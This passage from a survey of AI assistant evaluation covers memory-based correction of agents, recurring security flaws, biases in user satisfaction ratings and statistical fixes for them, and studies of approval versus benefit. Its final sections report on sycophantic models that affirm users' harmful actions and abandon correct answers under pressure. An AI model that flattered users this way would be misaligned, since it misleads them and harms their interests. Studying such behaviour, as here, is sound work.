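| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

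The memory is frozen and users can't prompt the agent again during the test, so any benefit must come from earlier corrections. The "no memory" column is the baseline. On ClawArena, the checks accounted for much of the gain. Giving Luna the relevant rules as plain text reduced violations to 49.8%, and checking reduced them further to 34.7%. On MemoryArena, the text alone reduced Luna's violations to 14.3%, and checking lowered that by less than a point.

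These figures only approximate recurrence rates, because the denominator includes questions to which no preference applied. If a preference applied to only 60% of the questions, a violation rate of 12.6% would mean a failure on 21% of the questions where one applied. The scoring also covered everything in the simulated user's profile, including any preference that never came up during learning, and violating one of those would not be a repeated mistake.

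The simulated users are a further weakness. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with 790 moments from five researchers' work. The simulation accurately identified when a researcher would object (F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.906), but it identified the preference behind the objection in only 66.8% of cases.

Following more preferences did not make the agents better at the tasks themselves. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. In a separate coding test, where the feedback was about the task itself, Luna's quality score for first attempts at new tasks rose by 1.8 points, to 38.2, and Sol's by 1.6 points, to 38.6. An operator could therefore see a large fall in repeated complaints with little change in task success.

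### Security flaws that return after a fix

Guo and colleagues studied insecure code, a mistake that users often don't notice because the code can still work. They tested three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same open model. In each of 14 task sequences, an agent wrote code that worked but failed a security test. The researchers showed it the failing test, without naming the flaw, and asked for a fix. The agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. They then worked on zero, three or six unrelated tasks, followed by two more tasks with the same class of flaw.

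In a new session, the agents reintroduced the flaw in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. The 0.8-point difference is indistinguishable from zero. The correction came from a test rather than a user, but it was specific and the agents had acted on it successfully.

The next table shows what helped when no other tasks came in between.

| What carried over from the fix | Variants of the fixed task | Other tasks with the same class of flaw |
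|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix (baseline) | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| Same session, with the fix still in the conversation | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| New session with the agent's own note | 13.9% | 13.9% |

When the fix was still in the conversation, the agents avoided the flaw much more often on close variants of the task, which shows that they could write the secure version. The fix made no detectable difference on other tasks in the class. Notes also clearly helped on variants, but their smaller benefit on other tasks could be chance. No agent recorded the fix unless the researchers asked. When asked, the agents wrote notes in 28 of 36 cases, and in 13 of those they tied the lesson to particular functions or fields in the original task.

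General advice did not help much either. Guo and colleagues gave agents 218 published principles of secure coding, and the flaw still appeared in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 23.3% when agents received only the relevant principles. Neither rate differs measurably from the baseline. The rate fell to 16.7% when the researchers restated the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand. Useful lessons seem to be more specific than a general principle but broader than the details of one task.

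PRECEPT automates the search for lessons at that level. It revises a library of principles against an agent's failures on hundreds of training tasks, and keeps a revision only if fresh runs show that it helps without breaking too much working code. With this library, recurrence on the sequences fell to 11.5%, compared with 15.0% for the agents' own notes. Because this reduction came from a long training process, it provides little evidence of what an agent can learn from one correction.

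A system that improves may show a rising recurrence rate unless the baseline covers the same cases, as a second version of the experiment shows. In 20 of 42 cases, agents that had the library from the start wrote secure code at the first task in all five attempts, so there was nothing to correct. In 17 of the remaining cases, they wrote the flaw, fixed it and went on to the later tasks, where it returned in 24.5% of attempts. This rate was higher than the earlier 11.5% because the library had already prevented the easier mistakes and left the harder ones. Without the library, the rate on the same 17 cases was 32.0%.

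The library did not help with larger pieces of software. On tasks from real projects, only about 13% of the working code was secure, with or without it. In 10 of the 30 test tasks that Guo and colleagues examined, the agent never opened a principle. In most of the others, it made most of its edits long after it last read one. Part of the problem is that the agent did not always act on the lessons it had, but about half of the tasks also required knowledge of how the project handled security.

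### How stored lessons can reproduce errors

Memory can also keep a mistake alive. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how this might happen in agents that write lessons for themselves:

1. An agent draws a wrong rule from a past task and stores it.
2. The rule leads it to take a wrong action in a later task.
3. The agent keeps a record of that task, including the wrong action.
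4. It later draws new lessons from its records and arrives at the same wrong rule.

Deleting the original rule doesn't end the cycle, because the records still contain the actions it caused. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, is to keep the raw records and whether each task succeeded, write new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and discard it afterwards.

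They compared four memory designs across three models and three sets of tasks: household chores in a text world, online shopping and elementary science. After ten rounds of learning, average success on new tasks was as follows.

| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

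Adding stored lessons to the records lowered average success by about four points. Even the weaker designs usually helped, though, because a plain agent that kept nothing averaged about 41%. In a closer comparison, Wang and colleagues changed only whether the agent kept or discarded its guidance. Discarding it raised success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% with the Llama-4-Scout model, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

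These agents learn from whether a task succeeded, and no user corrects them. A user who noticed the wrong action might break the cycle at step 2, or might give a vague complaint that the agent turns into another wrong rule. The experiments don't address either possibility.

The evidence for the cycle is also weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents that retrieved it had a success rate at least five points lower than agents that did not. In most of the settings they examined, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. Hard tasks alone could produce this association if agents kept retrieving the same family of lessons for tasks they would have failed anyway. The comparison of designs shows that storing lessons can hurt, but the cause could be simpler than reproduction. For example, a lesson may be correct for one task and wrong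 for the next.

### Applying a correction where it does not belong

An agent can bring its recurrence rate down to zero by applying every correction everywhere. Imagine that a user asks for shorter answers to quick factual questions, and that 20 of the next 100 requests are of that kind. Assistant C ignores the correction half the time and gives 10 long answers where the user wanted short ones. Assistant D shortens everything. Its recurrence rate is 0% against C's 50%, but it has also cut short 80 answers that the user wanted in full. A second rate captures this:

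over-application rate = wrong applications / occasions on which the correction does not apply

D scores 80 out of 80, and C scores zero if it doesn't change the other answers. Like recurrence, over-application needs a baseline, because some of those answers might have been too short anyway.

*RLVF* (2024) measured how far models followed 100 pieces of feedback, both on requests each piece was meant for and on requests it was not. Many tests cover only the first kind of request. *BenchPreS* (2026) lists four earlier benchmarks that check whether a model applies a preference, but not whether it leaves the preference out when it doesn't fit.

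*PRECEPT* describes a principle that Codex's library had acquired from one class of flaw, about filling in text templates with a standard Python function. Codex then applied it to web templates that mark their blanks with double braces, which the function treats differently, and a greeting that should have read "Hello, Alice!" came out with the name in braces. Attempts that opened this principle failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. The recurrence rate does not reflect this damage, because Guo and colleagues count a flaw only in code that otherwise works, so broken code counts as a success. They therefore also require the share of working code to stay above a minimum.

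Over-application often begins when a system decides what to remember. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) use a small model to extract preferences from conversations. The model finds 97.5% of the real preferences, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct, and the system relies on later steps to filter out the errors. That filtering gets harder as memory grows. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged TellOnce's library from 47 rules to 497, the share of selected rules that applied fell from 84.8% to 70.2%, and the share of applicable rules that were selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. The larger library therefore made both over-application and missed rules more likely.

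Dropped preferences can make memory worse than none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, ran scripted tests in which the right way to do a task reversed partway through. A system that kept all its old memories succeeded 21.0% of the time after the reversal, and one with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. A third system, which withdrew a memory once newer evidence contradicted it, reached 95.0%. They also give a condition for when old memories do net harm. Let ξ be the probability that the system retrieves an outdated memory, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the benefit it gets from memories that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

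ξ × η > b

If a system retrieves an outdated preference 60% of the time and follows it half of those times, its other memories must raise its success rate by more than 30 percentage points to make up for it.

A preference can also be current but irrelevant. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that mentions a user's past interest in cosmetic surgery while recommending a hotel. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memories from one part of a user's life distorted 18 models' answers about another. The median model failed on 53% of cases. Users would see a far lower rate in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers failed.

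Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a separate set of requests for which the memories were relevant. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on irrelevant memories, 4%, but failed to make full use of relevant ones in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of cases with irrelevant memories and 2% with relevant ones, so which model looks better depends on which failure an operator measures. The researchers then made the system stricter about which memories it retrieved. Averaged over the models they tested, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, mainly because the system now retrieved few memories of any kind, and failures to use relevant ones rose from 20% to 97%.

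Gentler methods do less damage but also achieve less. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model choose the memories, failures from irrelevant ones fell from 50% to 31%, but failures to use relevant ones rose from 19% to 27%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept every memory but sorted them by topic before showing them to the model. This reduced the intrusions by 8.8% on average and preserved memory's useful effects.

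## Satisfaction ratings and the people who give them

Corrections and repeated mistakes concern particular faults, so to find out whether users are satisfied overall, operators usually ask them to rate answers. A rating is one person's judgement at one moment, based on their own scale and expectations. Any of these can change while the system stays the same.

### What a rating records

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which 115 Chinese speakers planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant. After each conversation, the participants scored every reply from 1 to 5. The instructions defined a 4 as satisfying and helpful but still improvable, and a 5 as having no obvious better alternative. Even with these definitions, some people can think of a better reply far more often than others.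 If one person therefore gives mostly 4s and another gives mostly 5s, the average rises whenever the second person rates more often.

Users' expectations also affect ratings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chat tools in late 2025. People whose first such tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, while people who had started with another tool gave it 2.82. The paper attributes the gap to the first tool setting the standard for later ones. The second group may also have been more demanding to begin with, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the average depends on how many raters come from each group. About 72% of the people rating ChatGPT had started with it, and the overall average was 3.78. If their share fell to 50%, the average would fall to 3.49 without anyone changing their opinion.

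Expectations may also rise for everyone at once. In *UXBench*, Hong and colleagues suggest that people expect more of assistants as models become more capable, although they did not test this. If expectations rise as fast as answers improve, ratings will stay flat and the operator won't see the improvement.

### Thumbs, scores, choices and surveys

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only whether an answer was good enough for the person rating it. If an answer improves from terrible to poor, the user still presses thumbs-down. A 1–5 score can record that improvement, but someone has to decide which scores count as satisfied. Wang and colleagues count a 3 as dissatisfied, although their instructions describe it as neutral. By that rule, participants were satisfied with 84% of the replies. Scores can also miss small differences between good answers. In a test by Hong and colleagues, scoring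 each answer separately from 1 to 4 produced ties in 60% of 30 pairs.

Asking people to choose between two answers shown side by side avoids ties and reduces the effect of how strictly each person rates, since a strict user and a generous one can prefer the same answer. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong and colleagues trained models to predict which of two answers a user would prefer. A model trained on users' side-by-side choices was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for one trained on likes and dislikes and 50% for guessing. The two models also differed in design, and testing on pairs favoured the model trained on pairs, so the gap overstates the advantage of choices. A choice also doesn't show whether the user was satisfied, because they may have picked the better of two bad answers. An operator who wants to track improvement this way has to keep old answers to compare with new ones.

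Delayed surveys ask about weeks or months of use. Their ratings can reflect faults that users discovered after the conversation, but they also depend on price, speed and the design of the app, as well as the quality of the answers. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all scored between 3.78 and 3.80 on a five-point scale. The tools may be equally good, or the scale may be too coarse to separate them. Ratings for particular tasks did differ. For technical work, Claude scored 4.00 among its users and Gemini scored 3.19 among its own.

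Surveys have a selection problem too. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit. Among people who finished the questionnaire, 81.4% reported using AI chat tools daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. ChatGPT's average rating was 3.83 among those who finished and 3.50 among those who stopped. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 20 of the people who stopped had rated ChatGPT, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

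### How silence distorts the average

Most conversations get no rating at all. Suppose a system has 10,000 conversations in a month and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. The next month, the system is just as good, but dissatisfied users leave a rating only 2% of the time, perhaps because they have noticed that rating changes nothing.

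| | Thumbs-up from 8,000 satisfied users | Thumbs-down from 2,000 dissatisfied users | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Second month | 80 | 40 | 67% |

The size of the error is easier to see with ratios than with percentages:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (rating rate of the satisfied / rating rate of the dissatisfied)

The true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users is 4 to 1 in both months. In the first month, satisfied users rate a quarter as often as dissatisfied ones, so the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down is 1 to 1. In the second month, they rate half as often, so the ratio is 2 to 1. An operator who assumed that rating habits had stayed the same would conclude that the true ratio had doubled to 8 to 1, and that satisfaction had risen from 80% to 89%.

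The number of ratings gives only a weak warning. If users had kept their old rating habits, a real rise to 89% would have produced about 89 thumbs-up and 44 thumbs-down, compared with 80 and 40 here. A count of around 80 varies by about 9 from month to month by chance, so the operator couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Users who rarely rate may also want different things. Silent users and light raters make up 65.6% of the users in *UXBench Pro*, even though Hong and colleagues built it from sessions containing explicit negative feedback. They compared answers that an assistant wrote with and without a short profile of the user. A model trained on users' preferences estimated that 62.8% of expressive users and 61.3% of critical users would prefer the answers written with the profile, but only 39.5% of silent users and 38.1% of light raters would. The overall figure was 45.2%, or 49.9% with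 each group weighted equally. An operator who listened only to expressive and critical users would therefore conclude that profiles help, even though the model estimated that most users would prefer answers written without them. The silent users never confirmed these estimates.

### Inverse propensity weighting

If an operator knows how likely each person was to leave a rating, it can correct the average. Statisticians call this probability the propensity, and the correction is to divide each rating by it. Each thumbs-up in the example comes from a group in which one user in 100 rates, so it stands for 100 conversations. Each thumbs-down in the first month stands for 25:

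80 / 0.01 = 8,000 satisfied

80 / 0.04 = 2,000 dissatisfied

8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000) = 80%

In the second month, the 40 thumbs-down each stand for 50 conversations, which again gives 2,000 dissatisfied users and the true 80%. But if the operator still assumes that 4% of dissatisfied users give a rating, it counts only 1,000 of them and calculates satisfaction as 8,000 / 9,000, or 89%. The correction fails when rating habits change and the operator doesn't notice.

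The calculation above divides by the sum of the weights, which Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) call the self-normalised form in *Recommendations as Treatments*. A simpler form divides by the number of conversations, 10,000. It is exactly right on average if the propensities are right, but it is noisier here. With about 80 thumbs-up, each standing for 100 conversations, chance moves the simple estimate by about 9 percentage points and the self-normalised one by about 2.5. However, self-normalising introduces a small bias.

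The propensities are hard to know because they depend on satisfaction, which the operator can't see for people who didn't rate. In the first month, the operator has only two counts, 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, from which to work out three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the rating rate in each group. The counts fit a satisfaction rate of 80%, with 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users rating. They also fit a satisfaction rate of 50%, with 1.6% of each group rating, and more data of the same kind would not show which is true.

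#### Early work on recommenders

Researchers on recommender systems studied this problem well before chat assistants were common. Ratings are missing at random if the chance that one is missing depends only on observed data, and not missing at random if it depends on the missing rating itself. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) describe a 2006 survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s internet radio, 64.85% of whom said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

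Marlin and colleagues then asked the same people to rate ten songs chosen at random. Scores of 4 and 5 were several times rarer than in the ratings the users had chosen to give. Part of the difference arose because the radio service played songs that people were expected to like. About 1,700 ratings of songs that appeared in both sets agreed well, so the users hadn't just changed their minds. The missing ratings made the songs at Yahoo! look better than they were, but in the thumbs example they make the assistant look worse, so an operator can't assume the direction of the error.

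Schnabel and colleagues showed that a raw average can be badly misleading. They filled in a table of film ratings so that they knew every value, then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to be included. One set of predictions gave 5 stars to some 1-star films, and another gave 5 stars to 4-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better. Weighting the ratings by their propensities recovered the true errors almost exactly, but the researchers already knew each rating's chance of being revealed because they had set it.

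When the propensities are unknown, Schnabel and colleagues estimate them from a small random sample of people who are asked for a rating:

propensity of a given rating = (its share of the ratings received × overall rating rate) / its share in the random sample

In the first month of the example, half the thumbs are down, 1.6% of conversations get a rating, and a random sample would find about 20% of users dissatisfied. The propensity of dissatisfied users, meaning their probability of leaving a rating, is therefore 0.5 × 0.016 / 0.20 = 4%, which is correct. Using this to estimate overall satisfaction is circular, because the random sample already shows that about 80% of users are satisfied. The weights are useful for questions the sample is too small to answer, such as how satisfaction differs between topics, provided that rating habits are the same across topics. In the Yahoo! data, weighting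 based on about 2,700 randomly requested ratings nearly halved a recommender's squared prediction error, from 1.891 to 0.989.

Another method uses known characteristics, such as age or location, to predict who will rate. It needs no random sample, but it works only if satisfaction has no effect on who rates beyond what those characteristics predict. Most of the Yahoo! users said their satisfaction did affect whether they rated.

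#### Current practice with chat assistants

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, apply related methods to language models at Cisco, a network equipment company. They cite a deployed assistant whose raw feedback suggested a quality of 34%. The corrected figure, an estimate from an earlier publication of theirs, was 83%.

Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and then weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the ratings. This helps when users rate some topics more often than others, but it doesn't correct for dissatisfied users rating more often within every topic. If the thumbs example held in each topic, the estimate for every topic would be 50%, and so would the weighted average.

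Morandi and Viswanathan therefore also give the model rough prior information about how often users leave a thumbs-up and how much more readily they leave a thumbs-down. They tested this on simulated thumbs, treating GPT-4's scores of a public set of answers as the truth. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, versions of the method without the prior information by 22 to 33, and the version with it by 4 to 13. They write that any operator can get this information from its own feedback records, but the counts alone can't supply it, because equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down are consistent with very different rating habits. An operator would need outside evidence, such as a survey of randomly chosen users. Meta's question in randomly chosen Reels sessions is one way to collect it, although people can ignore a survey too.

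### Predicting the missing ratings

An operator can have a model predict the ratings it lacks instead of weighting the ones it has. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works for individual users by comparing the model's score for each of 6,474 replies to 90 users with the score that the user gave. The language models in the table are all Qwen3-8B, a small model, with different instructions and information. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in the pattern of scores, and 0 would mean none.

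| Method | Correlation with the user's own scores |
|---|---|
| LLM judges that know nothing about the user | 0.13–0.21 |
| Reusing the user's score for a similar earlier reply | 0.33 |
| LLM judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 |

To build the memory, a model compares replies the user rated 3 with those rated 4, and the 4s with the 5s, and writes down what made the difference for that user. Predicting scores with this memory clearly beats using a generic judge, but reusing an old score does almost as well without reading the new reply. Much of the gain must therefore come from knowing how generously the user scores. The memory helps more with finding dissatisfied users, with an F1 score of 0.37 compared with 0.24 for reusing old scores. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.36 with users' scores, so they account for only about 13% of the variation. A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached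 a correlation of 0.42 on a subset of 20 users.

Wang and colleagues also adjust the predictions to each user's scale. One method ranks the replies a user received by predicted score and assigns scores in the proportions the user gave in the past. If 30% of someone's earlier scores were 5s, the top 30% of the new replies get a 5. This makes individual predictions more accurate, but an operator who repeated it every month would get the same average each time, however much the system improved. Wang and colleagues avoid this in PersTurnBench, a benchmark in which the memory-based judge scores new replies from seven assistants at 300 points in the old conversations. They set the conversion using the original replies and keep it unchanged for the new ones, so better replies can score higher.

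*UXBench* sets an easier task, predicting whether a user liked or disliked an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 26 models without special training, with 75.3% correct. It recognised 89.1% of satisfied users but only 61.5% of dissatisfied ones, and every model leaned towards "satisfied". Three customer service experts got between 66% and 74% right on samples of 50, so even people often can't tell from a conversation whether somebody else was satisfied.

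Such a judge understates changes. If its error rates stay constant, then

measured change = true change × (share of satisfied users recognised + share of dissatisfied users recognised − 1)

For Claude Opus 4.7 the factor is 0.891 + 0.615 − 1 = 0.51, so a true rise of 10 points in satisfaction would appear as about 5. For DeepSeek V3, which recognised 99.7% of satisfied users and 11.6% of dissatisfied ones, the same rise would appear as about 1. Changing the judge can affect the measured satisfaction rate far more than changing the assistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 93.3% of DeepSeek R1's answers satisfying, while GPT-5.2 judged 33.5% satisfying.

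Hong and colleagues also trained a judge on about 17,000 likes and dislikes. It was more balanced, correctly identifying 82.1% of satisfied users and 72.4% of dissatisfied ones. But its training data came only from people who press the buttons, so applying it to silent users means assuming that they react in the same way. If they don't, the ratings it predicts for them can carry over the selection bias in the training data.

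Knowing about the user seems to help a judge mostly with style. When the judge in *UXBench Pro* also saw a user's profile, its accuracy at picking the preferred answer rose from 62% to 76% in cases that depended on style. Its accuracy did not change in cases that depended on recognising the user's current situation or underlying need, which a judge can often work out from the conversation.

### What dissatisfied users object to

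A change in the average rating can mean different things depending on why users give bad ratings. In *UXBench*, a language model sorted 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction by cause, with human checks. Long-winded or repetitive answers accounted for 34.3%, incomplete ones for 24.8%, misunderstood requests for 11.5% and factual errors for 11.0%. In *UXBench Pro*, factual errors accounted for 6.8%.

The delayed survey's results were different. When Awan and colleagues asked people for their greatest frustration, 22.4% of the answers mentioned made-up facts and 7.6% mentioned long-windedness. Timing may explain the difference, because users notice at once that an answer is too long but may discover a false statement days later or never. However, the two studies cover different people and products, so timing may not be the reason.

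Hong and colleagues also checked how often seven assistants could give a satisfying answer where an earlier one had failed. They call this the repair rate.

| Original fault | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 0.548 |
| Misunderstood request | 0.531 |
| Too long or repetitive | 0.328 |
| Poor formatting | 0.324 |
| All faults | 0.429 |

A model trained on users' preferences classified each new answer as satisfying or not. It may have classified some answers as satisfying when they replaced one false statement with another, so the true repair rate for factual errors could be lower than measured. Excess length is easier to detect from the text alone than false statements are.

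Long-windedness and formatting together account for 34.7% of the cases. If assistants repaired these problems as often as they repair factual errors, the overall repair rate would rise by almost 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 if they repaired every factual error. A higher average rating may therefore mostly reflect shorter, tidier answers, and a large gain in accuracy might barely change it.

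### Reading a change in the average

If the average rating rises while the same people rate the same kinds of conversation, with the same habits, scales and expectations, the operator can conclude only that these people approve of the answers more at the moment of rating. The answers may not be more accurate or serve people better, since users can approve of flattery, as the overly agreeable GPT-4o update showed.

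If the group of users who leave ratings may have changed, an operator can calculate how much rating habits would have to change to explain the result. A rise from 50% to 67% positive doubles the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. The same rise would occur if dissatisfied users rated half as often, which a small change to the page might cause. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the ratio by nine, which is much harder to attribute to habits alone. Comparing each user's ratings with their own earlier ones removes differences in how generously people rate, but it leaves out everyone who has stopped rating or stopped using the system.

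To check whether users' expectations have changed, the operator can mix answers from the old version with those from the new one, without telling users which is which. Suppose the old version averaged 4.0 last year, and today's users give the new version 4.0 and the old version 3.6 on the same kinds of request. The average hasn't changed since last year, but today's users rate the new answers 0.4 points higher than the old ones. If they are similar to last year's raters and use the scale in the same way, the fall in the old version's rating from 4.0 to 3.6 measures how far expectations have risen.

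## When users approve of what serves them badly

A system's average rating doesn't show whether its answers serve users' considered interests, even if the operator has solved every problem of who rates and how, including non-response bias.

### The case for trusting approval

One good reason to take approval at face value is that users know why they asked. Someone who wants three lines for a text message is a better judge of whether three lines are enough than a researcher with a rubric for thoroughness. Another is that overruling users means substituting someone else's judgement, often that of the company running the system, which has its own interests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's in Charge?* that an assistant risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions.

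The argument is much stronger for goals than for facts. Users can decide that they want a short answer about a medicine, but when they rate it they often can't tell whether the dose is right. If missing facts are the problem, supplying them should change the ratings. A trial registered for 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, is designed to test this. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. US adults answer 40 multiple-choice questions, see an AI's response to 30 of them and rate each response from one to five stars. Some learn the correct answer before rating and others only afterwards. The gap between the two groups' ratings of wrong responses would measure how much users' approval depends on not knowing the correct answer.

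### Better work, lower ratings

Researchers can also compare ratings with a separate measure of how well people did. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 knowledge workers each write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. About half had a planning aid for the first brief, and nobody had it for the second. After the worker's first request, the aid displayed fields for the intended reader, message and goal, and then options for breaking the task into parts.

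| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Reported mental load, first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

Workers with the aid wrote better first briefs. A language model scored these briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters scored a sample of 107 briefs from both tasks and put the gain on first briefs at 0.44 points. But workers with the aid rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A product team choosing between the two versions by helpfulness ratings would have dropped the aid.

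The workers may have been right. Using the aid took them more than 11 extra minutes, and by the model's scoring it moved a middling brief only to about the 61st percentile. The human raters saw a larger gain, but they also saw the briefs' formatting, and briefs written with the aid had more headings. Some people would reasonably choose to save the time and forgo the improvement.

But the workers gave their ratings before some of the benefits appeared. On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes, yet those who had used the aid earlier scored 0.07 points higher and wrote clearer instructions to the AI. Each worker had also used only one version of the interface on the first brief, so they couldn't compare results. Students can likewise feel that they learn less from teaching that works better. A helpfulness rating may therefore have reflected the aid's drawbacks accurately but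 missed many of its benefits.

The recall result is weaker evidence. Only 159 people returned for the follow-up, and they just had to name what they had written about. Kewenig and colleagues estimate that the aid multiplied the odds of recalling the first topic by about 5, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 21.

Approval can also fail to predict which users benefit. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write about what they were grateful for, or write a letter of thanks. An AI helper asked some of them questions to prompt reflection, and they could mark each question as helpful or not. Among the 110 people who rated at least one question, those who marked a larger share as helpful also reported a better experience of the software (a correlation of 0.33). They did not have detectably larger gains in life satisfaction, mood, gratitude or feeling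 uplifted (correlations from −0.09 to 0.15).

This exploratory analysis can't rule out a modest relationship. With 110 people, an observed correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. People also liked about 87% of the questions on average, which left little variation in approval and made any correlation harder to detect.

In the same experiment, the other participants had a helper that suggested text as they typed. They rated the software higher than the people who got questions did, and their balance of positive over negative feelings improved, while that of the people who got questions did not. But the people who got questions considered the text more their own. Which version served people better depends on whether they wanted a better mood or a letter that felt like their own.

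### Approval of agreement

Sycophancy is the most studied way of winning approval without serving the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or other harms. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people, and in some of these, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the conflict and more eager to use the model again. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, participants also rated the sycophantic model higher for quality and trust. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view.

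Some of those participants were presumably in the right and had nothing to repair. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not how the quarrels ended. Even so, people rated advice higher when it left out the other person's side, which someone deciding whether to apologise would probably want to hear.

benmtappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that to measure the harm from people adopting sycophantic AI, researchers must compare it with what those people would have used otherwise. For many, that might be a friend who also takes their side. This objection is fair when the question is whether chatbots make the world worse, but it matters less to an operator reading ratings. The operator usually has to choose between two versions of its own system, so the right experiment is to compare a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one.

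Users may not penalise a system that gives up correct answers under pressure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and measured each version's behaviour on standard tests. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others get feedback on emails they were writing. The table leaves out one version, which was mildly sycophantic.

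| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct after repeated challenges | Users' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | Lower than every other version |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% | Higher than the accurate version |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

The most agreeable version gave up almost every correct answer when challenged, yet its users were about as satisfied as those of the ordinary model. They had little chance to notice the fault, because opinions on a four-day working week have no correct answer and a complaint about the wrong headphones doesn't test general knowledge. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. For these tasks, users may have been right that the accurate version was less pleasant and no more useful. The danger is that an operator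 would rely on the same ratings for questions of medicine or law, where the difference between 82% and 9% matters a great deal.

The results also suggest that more flattery doesn't always earn more approval. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users most of the time.

Some people prefer agreeable answers for reasons they would probably endorse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,075 participants. When people could choose among response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Wanting to feel understood is reasonable, but over three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social lives and nearly as likely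 to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. This suggests a harm they could not have weighed when they first chose, and perhaps a change in what they wanted.

Feeling understood also depends on more than the reply. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI's higher ratings over human partners came mainly from people who had chosen to talk to an AI and then did so. When a language model scored the conversations, its scores showed no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to people who had chosen it and to people who had not.

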